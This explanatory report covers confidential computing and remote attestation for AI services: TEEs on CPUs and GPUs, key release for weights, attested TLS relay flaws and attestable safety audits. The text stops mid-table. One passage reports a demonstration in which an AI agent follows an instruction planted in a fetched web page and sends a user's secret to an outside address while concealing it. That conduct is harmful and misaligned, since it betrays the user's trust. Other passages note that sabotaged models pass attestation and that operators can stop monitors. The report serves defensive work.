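# Confidential computing as a runtime safeguard for AI systems

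## Confidential computing and its proposed uses in AI

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software so that the people who control the computer can neither read the data being processed nor change the program unnoticed. It relies on features built into processors, and it lets someone elsewhere verify which program is running. Cloud companies sell it to customers with sensitive data. In AI, companies and researchers have proposed using it to protect users' prompts and the models themselves, and more recently to show outsiders that a company's safety software is running.

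### The gap, and how hardware fills it

Computers hold data in three states: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Encryption on disks and networks is routine. Data in use is harder to encrypt because a processor ordinarily needs the plain numbers to add or multiply them. While a program runs, its data is readable in memory, and anyone with enough control over the machine can copy it, including a cloud company that rents the machine to a customer. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, this exposure has made some customers reluctant to move sensitive work to the cloud.

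In principle, cryptography alone could close the gap. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted throughout, and secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees the others' inputs. Both are very slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a multi-party system that needs about five minutes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) from a language model with 7 billion parameters. It also cites a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters on confidential hardware. This difference in speed is the main reason people propose using confidential hardware, even though it requires trusting the hardware and its maker.

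A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. In the usual definition, from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a TEE provides some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data inside it, or alter the code. These parties include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and the infrastructure's administrators and owner. The Consortium uses the term "confidential computing" only for TEEs that are hardware-based and attested. A TEE is attested if the hardware can issue a signed statement of which software the TEE started with, which can then be checked from another machine in a process called remote attestation.

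The Consortium insists on hardware because each layer of a computer can undermine the layers above it. Someone who tampers with the operating system can disable the rules it enforces, whereas rules built into the hardware sit below all the software. In the designs that ANSSI describes, the memory chips outside the processor hold only encrypted data. The processor fetches some of this data, decrypts it with a key that no outside software can read, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The Consortium's stated goal is to make attacks by the machine's owner not worth the effort, rather than to achieve perfect security, and it concedes that some attackers, such as states, weigh that effort differently.

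TEEs on servers come in two main forms. The smaller is the enclave in the strict sense, best known from Intel's SGX. A programmer splits an application in two and puts the sensitive part inside the enclave, with narrow, checked channels to the rest. The protected part may be small enough for a reviewer to read, but splitting the application is laborious, and this kind of enclave worked poorly with memory-hungry programs and with special hardware such as graphics processors. The larger form, the confidential virtual machine, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and programs. AMD introduced it as SEV, and Intel (TDX) and Arm (CCA) have their own versions. Existing programs run in it without changes to their source code. Because AI systems are large and need special chips, most current proposals for AI assume confidential virtual machines, though many authors still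 call them enclaves.

The convenience comes with a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A bug anywhere in it can undo the protection. Confidential computing removes the operator's own operating system and hypervisor from this base, but a confidential virtual machine adds a good deal of other software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lists the firmware, the guest operating system's kernel, the start-up system, the container software and the application itself, as well as closed firmware from the processor's maker that must also be trusted. ANSSI adds that cloud companies often insert their own code into the customer's virtual machine, some of which the customer cannot inspect.

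A TEE also does not ensure that the software inside it handles data properly. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a program in a confidential virtual machine can still use the network and write to disk. A program that sends every prompt to an advertiser will do so under full hardware protection, so somebody has to read the code.

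### From processors to AI accelerators

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has the weights and the model's design has the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of training and inference efficiently; the most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). During inference, the weights and the user's prompt must be unencrypted on the accelerator, which is a separate chip from the main processor. A TEE in the main processor is therefore not enough, and the protection must extend to the accelerator and the data passing between the two chips.

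Confidential computing came to ordinary processors years before it came to AI accelerators. Engineers worked on secure coprocessors from the 1980s. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, dates Arm's TrustZone to 2004, Apple's Secure Enclave in the iPhone 5S to 2013, Intel's SGX to 2015, and Microsoft's and Google's cloud offerings to between 2017 and 2019. (TrustZone isolates code but, as ANSSI notes, lacks the remote attestation that confidential computing needs.) *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), called on industry and academia to develop hardware security features for AI accelerators. By then researchers had run machine learning inside enclaves on ordinary processors. In one case that Brundage and colleagues cite, training a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against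 12.3 without the enclave, and the network ended up slightly less accurate. But cutting-edge models used specialised chips, and every new chip design would need a fresh investment in security. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023, and in November Microsoft Azure's *Preview* (2023) offered customers confidential virtual machines that combined the H100 with AMD processors. General release followed in 2024, and Allen and colleagues list several later NVIDIA chips that also support confidential computing.

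### Who distrusts whom

Four parties are involved. The user sends prompts and receives responses. The provider offers the AI model as a service. The operator runs the physical machines and may be the provider itself or a cloud company. The verifier checks an attestation and may be the user, a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out security requirements for such a service in which, as a design rule, the model's owner, the user and the company hosting the model each treat the others as possible attackers.

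Users may suspect the provider or the operator of reading, keeping or sharing their prompts. They may also doubt that they are getting what the provider advertises. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that saves money by running a less powerful model than the customer paid for. The provider has reason to worry about a separate operator, which could use ordinary access to its own machines to copy weights that were very expensive to produce. The provider also worries about users, since some of them will try to use the model to cause harm.

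An operator that is a separate company wants to assure everyone that it cannot see their data, but this conflicts with the wish it may also have to detect dangerous uses of its machines. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses how cloud companies monitor for misuse, and finds that monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing when customers rent the hardware themselves or have highly confidential work.

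Outside verifiers have mostly had to take the provider's word for which software runs in its data centres. Providers and users also have reason to distrust verifiers. A provider does not want an auditor to hold its weights, and a user gains little from hiding prompts from the provider if a regulator then collects them. Evaluators, in turn, may want to keep test questions secret from the provider, but they reveal the questions when they send them to a model through the provider's ordinary service.

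All four parties also have to trust the chipmaker. Trask and colleagues say an operator could break the resulting guarantee only by colluding with the manufacturer. This seems too generous, because ANSSI observes that chipmakers themselves exclude physical attacks from what they promise. ANSSI advises customers who think their cloud company may be hostile not to rely on confidential computing. Allen and colleagues likewise hold that users must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attack. On this view, the technology hinders intruders and prying administrators but does not make it safe to use a hostile operator. This limit is especially relevant to AI companies that run their own machines, because the company whose claims need checking also has physical possession of the hardware used to prove them.

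### Secrecy and proof of execution

The parties' worries call for two different things. One is secrecy, meaning that prompts stay hidden from the provider and the operator, or weights from the operator. The other is proof of execution, meaning evidence that stated software really runs. Trask and colleagues call these "privacy" and "veracity". Allen and colleagues write the goal of proof as an equation:

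Output = Program(Input)

The answer a user receives is the one the named program computes from that user's input, so nobody has replaced the program or altered the result.

To keep prompts secret, the user's device encrypts them, and they are decrypted only inside the TEE. The provider stores model weights encrypted and releases the key to a TEE only after verifying what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research organisation RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for weights whose theft would be most dangerous. They add that a company may want to block even its own direct access to such weights.

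Users can rely on a TEE to keep their data confidential only if they can verify what software it is running. Otherwise, that software could be forwarding their medical questions to an insurer, even if they encrypted their prompts before sending them. Verification does not depend on confidentiality in the same way, since a provider could make a system's inputs and outputs public and still want to prove which program processed them.

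Trask and colleagues used both at once in a test published in November 2026. Google wanted to keep the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model secret. MLCommons, which maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark, wanted to keep its private questions from Google, because questions that leak into training data inflate later scores. Both sides check the attestation of a TEE with an H100, then send in their secrets over encrypted connections, and only aggregate results come out. The test is a substantial advance on the group's 2024 pilot with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which used the old open model GPT-2 in place of a secret one and a benchmark of only five rows. The pilot took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and running the test took little more than one; the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The newer test ran on Google's own cloud, however,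 so the model's owner was also the operator. MLCommons would have had to trust Google less if the test had run on a third company's machines.

Secrecy and proof can conflict when the aim is to catch misuse. Suppose that a provider runs a chat model inside a confidential virtual machine. On Monday a customer asks for code that lists every file on a network, on Wednesday for code that encrypts folders, and on Friday for a polite note demanding payment. Each request could be innocent, but together they look like ransomware. On an ordinary service, software might link the three requests and an analyst could read the conversations. If the provider adds secrecy and changes nothing else, it sees only encrypted traffic, which the analyst cannot read. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that keeping everything derived from prompts inside the TEE makes it hard for providers to do safety monitoring. Merely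 promising not to keep data causes a milder version of this problem. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI wrote that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for customers under that promise judged each interaction separately.

Suppose the provider puts a guardrail inside the same TEE. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. If the TEE also keeps the week's requests in encrypted storage, the guardrail can read all three together and send out only a safety signal, perhaps the category "malware" and a severity. Attestation lets the customer check that the running software matches a version that reviewers have read and found to emit only that signal. It also lets a regulator confirm that the provider has not left the guardrail out. Secrecy alone would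 not allow either check. Attestation does not show how well the guardrail recognises ransomware, however. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong guardrails without making routine human access to content the default. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties that such designs still have to deal with.

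## How remote attestation works, step by step

Suppose a patient types a question about a blood test into a chat app. The provider runs its model on a rented server, in a confidential virtual machine with one GPU, and promises that no person will read the question. The app on the patient's phone can assess the server only from data that arrives over the network. Remote attestation lets the app use that data to decide whether to send the question.

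Most of the steps happen before the question leaves the phone. The server has to start up, record which software it loads, obtain the key to the model's weights and produce evidence that the phone can check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for such a service. The company sol pbc has a working example, a journaling app that can send text to a model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's cloud. *confidential processing* by jer and extro (2026) describes what the app verifies first and which checks it still lacks.

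### The chip's signing key

The evidence depends on digital signatures, which use two keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. On AMD's server processors, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, the firmware derives the private key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version of the chip's security software. A chip with outdated firmware therefore cannot produce signatures that match the newer version's key. AMD issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine AMD chip running a given version of that software. The app already holds AMD's root key and uses it to check the certificate. On Intel's machines, a special enclave holds the signing key.

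The sol pbc app reads the firmware version from the certificate and refuses to connect if it is below a minimum. That minimum is the version the company's machines reported when the company approved its software, which may not be AMD's newest. The app also does not yet check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so it would still accept a chip whose certificate AMD had withdrawn. Revocation matters because anyone who extracts a chip's private key, as researchers have done through physical attacks, can sign false evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the operator responsible for guaranteeing that the key has not leaked, which is awkward when the operator is one of the parties under suspicion.

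### Measuring the software

What the chip signs is a report, and the most important item in it is the measurement, a hash of the software that the machine has loaded. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number. Servers load their software in stages, each of which starts the next. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next component before handing over control, and folds the result into a running value:

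new value = H(old value, H(component))

Here H is the hash function. Software can hash more data into the running value but cannot set it directly. A malicious program that loads third therefore cannot erase the record of its loading, because the second stage measured it before it ran.

A toy example with three-digit numbers shows the effect. The value starts at zero, and each folding step multiplies it by 7, adds the new component's fingerprint and keeps the last three digits. In the last two columns, the provider has secretly replaced the guardrail with one that flags nothing.

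| Component, in loading order | Fingerprint | Running value | Fingerprint after the swap | Running value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 314 | 314 | 314 | 314 |
| Operating system | 159 | 357 | 159 | 357 |
| Guardrail | 265 | 764 | 912 | 411 |
| Model server | 358 | 706 | 358 | 235 |

The model server is the same in both cases, but the final value is 235 instead of 706. This toy rule is easy to cheat, since a doctored model server with the fingerprint 829 would bring the value back to 706. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a component.

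Real systems often combine two records of how the machine started. For example, the sol pbc app checks AMD's signed report on the processor and a virtual TPM's signed statement of what the machine booted. A virtual TPM is a software version of the security chip that records boot measurements in many PCs.

### Where reference values come from

The number 706 is useful to the phone only if somebody has worked out that it is the right answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code of the program in the TEE, so each can confirm that it does not leak weights or prompts. But computers run compiled code, and whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the source.

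The cleanest remedy they list is a reproducible build. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, and the others compile the same source and check that they get an identical file. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the steps that package the program for the TEE. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on a version that a third party has built and vetted. The build tools can also be a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers' machines were downloading tools for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

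The company sol pbc publishes the build instructions for its disk image and a hash of every input. Nobody outside the company has yet rebuilt the image or audited the design. The approved reference values are part of the open-source app that users install, so the company cannot change which software the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. This also makes it harder to replace software quickly. In November 2026 the company introduced a new image because the old one had two security flaws, but the old image stayed in service while users updated, and it still passed attestation because even the updated app had both images on its approved list.

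### Adding the GPU

The patient's question will also pass through the GPU, which has its own signing key and certificates. In one version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the processor and the GPU each have a TEE. The program on the processor decrypts the question, encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends it across. In another, the processor passes along data that only the GPU can decrypt. The design also covers accelerators with no confidential features, by attaching them to the processor's TEE. Data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is not completely secure.

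When both chips have TEEs, there are two pieces of evidence, one leading back to AMD or Intel and the other to NVIDIA. The sol pbc app checks both on the user's device. An app could instead check only the processor's evidence and leave the GPU to the software in the confidential virtual machine. That is reasonable if the measured software refuses to use a GPU whose evidence fails, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the code. Two valid reports do not by themselves show that the chips are working together, so the user depends on the measured software to check the GPU's evidence and set up the encrypted channel to it. A model spread over many GPUs needs more evidence and has more connections to protect.

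### Releasing the key to the weights

The server now runs approved software but cannot use the model yet, because the provider stores the weights encrypted. The program in the TEE cannot contain the decryption key, since anyone may inspect its code. The key also cannot be kept only in the protected memory. As the vendor Confidential AI explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, machines start and stop all the time, and several may need the same long-lived secret.

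In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a separate key management service holds the key that decrypts the model weights. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to this service and sends a signed attestation that includes a newly generated public key. If the signature and measurement satisfy the service's policy, it encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back, so only the program in the TEE can decrypt it. In the toy example, the service would refuse to send the key to a machine that reported 235, and the model would not run there.

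The protection fails if an attacker can change the policy. It is most convenient to run the service in the cloud company's own key system, but an attacker who took over the provider's administrator account could then edit the policy and decrypt the weights. If the provider runs the service on its own machine, it avoids that risk but has to secure the machine and write the attestation checks correctly. The provider can also put the service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this, though it is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

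A customer can also have a company other than the cloud company check the evidence. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google now lets customers of one of its services use Intel's verification service to do this before keys are released. These checks don't restrain a model provider that keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. Key release protects the provider's model from others, and an outsider who wants to check on the provider needs their own evidence.

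### Tying the evidence to the conversation

The phone now connects to the server using TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web pages. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the two sides agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The server also presents a certificate for its name, which the phone can use to verify that it has reached the provider's server, but not which software is running there.

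To check that the attestation report is current, the phone sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the server has to include in the report that the hardware signs. Without the nonce, the provider could save a good report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's report.

A report can be genuine and fresh and still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. Attested TLS is a family of methods meant to prevent this. The signed report has a field that the software in the TEE can fill with any data, which the chip signs without interpreting. A common method puts the connection's public key, or a hash of it, in this field. If the matching private key exists only inside the TEE, only the TEE can complete the connection. Intel's original version, RA-TLS, embeds the evidence in the server's certificate, as *Why your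 RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* explains, so the phone receives it during the handshake.

The sol pbc app also checks the live connection. The machine signs a second statement over a value that both sides derive from the TLS session, so the app can confirm that the session ends inside the machine it has just verified. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back to a less protected service. According to jer and extro, the evidence from Apple's service and two smaller ones, Tinfoil and Privatemode, only identifies a key, while Meta produces a report for each connection and includes in it a random value from the handshake.

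If every check passes, the patient's phone encrypts the question and sends it. The TEE decrypts it and passes it to the GPU, the model computes an answer, and the answer returns over the same encrypted connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe services that decrypt the prompt before forwarding it to the TEE. Such a service can still protect the model's weights, but it does not hide the prompt from the company that runs it. Even when only the TEE decrypts the prompt, a little information leaks. On sol pbc's service, someone watching the network can see the size and timing of streamed answers, and the model server keeps saved state from recent prompts until newer data replaces it or the machine restarts.

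### Public logs of approved software

The provider usually writes the list of approved measurements, so it could target a single user. It could send one patient's phone a list with an extra entry for a build that copies prompts, and send everyone else the normal list. The patient's app would find that the build's measurement matched the list, and no other user would notice anything.

A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public list that the provider can add to but cannot rewrite, and the app accepts a measurement only if it appears there. To run the prompt-copying build, the provider would have to list it where any user or researcher could find it. Apple takes this approach with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a log, and users' devices communicate only with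 machines whose measurements match a build in the log.

A log leaves a record of bad software but does not prevent a provider from running it. The record helps only if someone examines the entries and can tell what each build does. Outsiders also need to check that everyone sees the same log, or the provider could show different users different logs. The sol pbc service has no such log yet. The company controls every key that signs its public records, and it plans a log outside its control but has set no date. Building the reference values into a public app gives some of the same protection, because the provider would have to give a user a different app to single them out.

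### Connections that reach the wrong machine

Two analyses published in 2026 found weaknesses in the step that ties evidence to a connection. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and a related proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for internet protocols. It used formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to test whether an attacker could defeat its stated goals. In both protocols, the evidence replaces the ordinary certificate that identifies the server, so the phone can check which software is running but not whose machine it is running on. This lets an attacker divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

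Diversion would do little harm if all those machines were secure, since the same software would treat the patient's question the same way. But Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a single compromised TEE anywhere against all connections of this kind. The attacker would not need access to the provider's data centre.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet then studied the related relay attack, in which a client accepts evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another. Assuming that diversion had already been fixed, they tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, using random numbers, the server's public key, a value derived from the handshake and combinations of these. All seven failed to prevent the attack. In a later draft, they and other researchers conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may never be enough on its own to secure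 the data that follows.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that a relay attacker must first extract the private key used for the connection, through physical access or a leak from the processor. The draft adds that faulty random-number generation could also make a key predictable. If a key does leak, the checks the user relies on to detect an impostor can still pass. The result does not mean that anyone on the network can read confidential prompts.

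The researchers found the relay weakness in Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data; in Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems; in Meta's AI system; and in demonstration code from the Confidential Computing Consortium. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed the Meta system extensively, but Sardar (2026) points out in *Relay attacks in intra-handshake attestation* that the review did not use formal methods. The NVD entry covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

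The draft counts 14 published security notices, some rated critical, but there are fewer separate flaws because three of the 14 describe the same Cocos AI vulnerability in different databases. Some of the other notices concern errors in particular products. Cocos AI could accept AMD evidence with an empty field for binding the connection, and Contrast's automatically generated rules missed some substituted software.

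Vendors responded at different speeds. The researchers made their first private report in October 2025. Cocos AI published a notice in March 2026, when no patch was available, and acknowledges the finding in *TLS and TEEs*. The Consortium's demonstration code was retired in July. Privasys, which had the same weakness in several libraries, switched in September to requesting evidence after the handshake. Edgeless published a notice in July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that the affected versions accepted any valid report with the expected measurements, whichever machine had produced it. Meta updated its specification, but the new version used another of the seven failed methods, and in September the researchers still considered Meta's system vulnerable.

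People disagree about how much this undermines confidential computing. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna is a vendor in this market, but the distinction is sound because the chips still measured and signed correctly. The flaw still matters to the patient, whose question could go to the wrong machine.

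One vulnerable proposal at the IETF was withdrawn in July 2026. The charter of the IETF's attested TLS working group requires support for fresh evidence on each connection and calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. One candidate, which Sardar helped write, finishes the normal TLS handshake first and then requests the evidence. Usama and Tiru (2026) argue that this leaves TLS unchanged and allows well-studied ways to bind evidence to a session. The second signature in sol pbc's service follows a similar idea. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a system that adds such a check to existing applications without changing them and verifies the server's identity separately.

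Evidence bound to the session does not show who owns the machine. The evidence from sol pbc's service, for instance, does not show where a machine is or whether the company owns it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a machine belongs to a trusted organisation where physical attacks are not feasible. This would help the patient, who mainly fears outsiders, more than a regulator scrutinising a provider that owns the machine.

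## What an attestation proves about a model and what it leaves open

When every check passes, the patient's phone has an encrypted connection to a genuine TEE that started with approved software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for securing the relay services that pass users' requests to AI models, notes that this evidence proves "code identity, not benignity". The patient probably cares more about whether the provider keeps the question and whether the answer is right. If somebody has read the code, the software's identity can establish whether the provider keeps the question, but it can't establish whether the answer is right.

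| Claim | Does attestation prove it? | Why, or what else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The server has loaded these weights | Yes, if the measured code checks them | Weights usually load after start-up, so the code has to hash them and refuse any others |
| The server uses this system prompt | Yes, on the same condition | A hash shows which text the server uses, but the verifier needs the text to know what it says |
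| This code handles the data | Yes, for code that the measurement covers | The verifier also needs source code, a way to match it to the running program, and a review |
| The server stores nothing | Only with a code review | Somebody has to confirm that no part of the code saves or sends out the data |
| This model got this score on this test | Only if the test also ran in an attested TEE | The signed result has to include hashes of the model and the test |
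| The service will keep running | No | The operator can switch the machine off |
| The model is safe | No | A hash identifies the model without describing its behaviour |
| The answer is correct | No | A model can run exactly as intended and still be wrong |

### Weights and system prompts

The measurement taken at start-up usually leaves out the model. Even a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, and providers replace models on a different schedule from operating systems, so the server loads the weights later and the measured software has to check them. WhatsApp's AI features work this way, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026). The software that starts first checks each model, prompt and program that arrives later against a log kept by Cloudflare, and includes the proof from the log in the attestation sent to the phone.

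Other ways of checking which model a service runs are slower or less certain. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys several. One system, zkLLM, produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. Another, TOPLOC, has the provider commit to compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, which reveal a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Both need the provider's cooperation. The only surveyed method that a customer can use alone is a statistical comparison of the service's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights. With about ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically caught a distortion about three times in four. If the weights are secret, the customer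 has no reference copy and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

A provider could also sign a receipt for each answer without special hardware. *AEX* (2026) proposes such receipts to tie a response to a request, and states that they do not prove which weights ran or rule out hidden prompts. With attested hardware, changing even one weight makes the check fail.

A hash identifies the model file precisely but doesn't show what the model does. If a provider compresses a model by rounding its weights, the hash changes completely, although the answers may barely change. A model sabotaged in training has a hash that looks like any other. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that such a model will pass attestation and run faithfully while giving manipulated answers. A hash becomes informative when the verifier can link it to something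 else, such as an open model's published weights, which anyone can download and test. For a secret model, the patient learns only that the server is running a file the provider has logged, perhaps the same one as yesterday.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the provider places before the user's messages. Meta logs hashes of its system prompts but keeps the text private. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined the prompt templates and the log proofs for prompts when it reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries. Other people can verify that a prompt's hash is on the log, but they can't read the prompt. If a medical service added an instruction to recommend a partner's clinic and logged the new hash, the patient's phone would still accept the attestation.

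### Code that passes and still fails

Someone has to read the attested code, and most people must rely on an auditor to do it. According to *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024), attestation alone is enough only for users who build and install the whole software stack themselves, on hardware that is correct and open to review.

Carefully designed code can still have many flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the audit found 28 issues before launch, eight of them high severity. In one case, the system read configuration settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run unapproved code that recorded users' messages, and the attestation would still have verified. In another, the measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's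 hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have exploited this omission to read protected memory. Meta fixed both problems. Of the 28 issues, it fully resolved 16, partly addressed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

A user's phone could not have detected either flaw, because every check it ran would have passed. Specialists found both in time during the audit, which is encouraging, but they may have missed others.

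Attestation is even harder for software that changes as it runs. *INTCC* (2026) points out that attestation covers a fixed program, while in interactive work such as data analysis or fine-tuning a model, people keep issuing new commands. It proposes recording the operations as they happen and proving to an auditor that they complied with a policy, without revealing them. Forough and colleagues observe that in an AI agent (a model that plans and uses tools such as web search), the text the model reads also helps determine what the system does next. A malicious document can therefore redirect the agent without changing the measured code.

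Some providers will also want to keep their code secret. The verifier then has a hash of a program that nobody outside the company has inspected, and can check only that the program has not changed. Meta reduces this problem by releasing its programs to eligible researchers and keeping only models and prompts private. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having an AI auditor examine material that a company will not show to outsiders, and using a TEE to prove how the audit ran. This would be better than having only a hash, but the verifier would have to trust the AI auditor's judgement, and any flaw it missed would stay hidden.

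### Storage, network traffic and availability

A claim that the server stores nothing is harder to check than a claim that it runs a particular program, because it has to hold for every part of the code. Meta supports the claim with several design choices. The program that receives requests has no database and does not write messages to storage. The program that runs the model has its persistent cache turned off, so nothing it computes for one request remains for the next. The phone resends the conversation each time, and Meta regularly restarts the machines. A reviewer can confirm these choices in the code, and attestation can then confirm that the reviewed code is running. A forgotten debugging log would make the claim false, which is why NCC Group's review also covered logging and performance metrics.

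Data can also leave over the network, because a confidential virtual machine does not by itself restrict network traffic. With agents, even well-reviewed code can leak data if the model's output determines what is sent. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with made-up data. A user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it, then later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page the agent fetched contained a malicious instruction. The agent followed it, sending the secret to an outside address and giving the user only the opening hours.

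Attestation would not have revealed the leak, since the approved software was running throughout. To address this, the researchers' system records the content, recipient and reason for every disclosure in a log that the user can read. The user could then discover the leak, but only after the secret had been disclosed. Attestation also does not cover requests that the provider handles on another, unattested system.

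An attestation does not guarantee availability. Forough and colleagues note that an operator can refuse to start a confidential virtual machine, slow it down, delay the attestation service or shut the machine off. None of this exposes the patient's question, because the phone sends nothing without a valid attestation. Interference matters more when the TEE contains a safeguard. If monitoring software runs on its own machine, an operator can stop that machine and leave the model running, even if the monitor passed attestation a week earlier.

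### Correct answers and safe models

An answer with a valid proof of execution can still be wrong because the input was false. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report for New York. A trusted computer can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. A language model can also give a wrong answer when the input is true. If it misreads a patient's blood test, the proof of execution is still valid.

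Attestation also does not prove that a model is safe. Forough and colleagues note that if someone has trained a model towards a harmful goal, a TEE will faithfully carry out the harmful behaviour. Adding a guardrail to the TEE does not change this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) warns developers not to advertise a system as safe on the basis of proof that a guardrail ran. Attestation can, however, connect a model to evidence about its behaviour, such as a test result.

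### Attaching a test result to a model

Providers already publish test results in model cards, documents that describe a model's training and performance. Readers have to trust that the provider ran the test honestly, on the model it sells. *Laminator* (2024) introduced the idea of running the test in a TEE, so that the hardware signs the result.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge extended the idea to safety audits. They assume that the provider will not reveal its weights, that the auditor will share its test only with a regulator, and that the machines belong to a third party that neither trusts. Their design has an optional preparation step, an audit and a check at the time of use.

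In the preparation step, the provider sends its encrypted weights to a TEE. The TEE compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) and signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and compressed versions. This step exists because some TEEs have too little memory for the full model.

For the audit, the auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The provider and the auditor then each check the attestation of a fresh TEE and send in their encrypted secrets. The TEE runs the test inside a sandbox, a restricted area that stops the model's code or the auditor's code from tampering with the measurements. Only one combined result comes out. The TEE signs a record of the form

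(hash of model, hash of test code and questions) → result

and publishes it in a transparency log.

When a user later connects to the service, another TEE downloads this record, loads the model and compares the model's hash with the audited one. If the hashes differ, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, the user receives each answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

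The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which at the time ran only on CPUs. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantized to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, a set of user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies. They ran the same tests without a TEE on a CPU with the same number of cores, and on a GPU with the unquantized model.

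| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU without TEE, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
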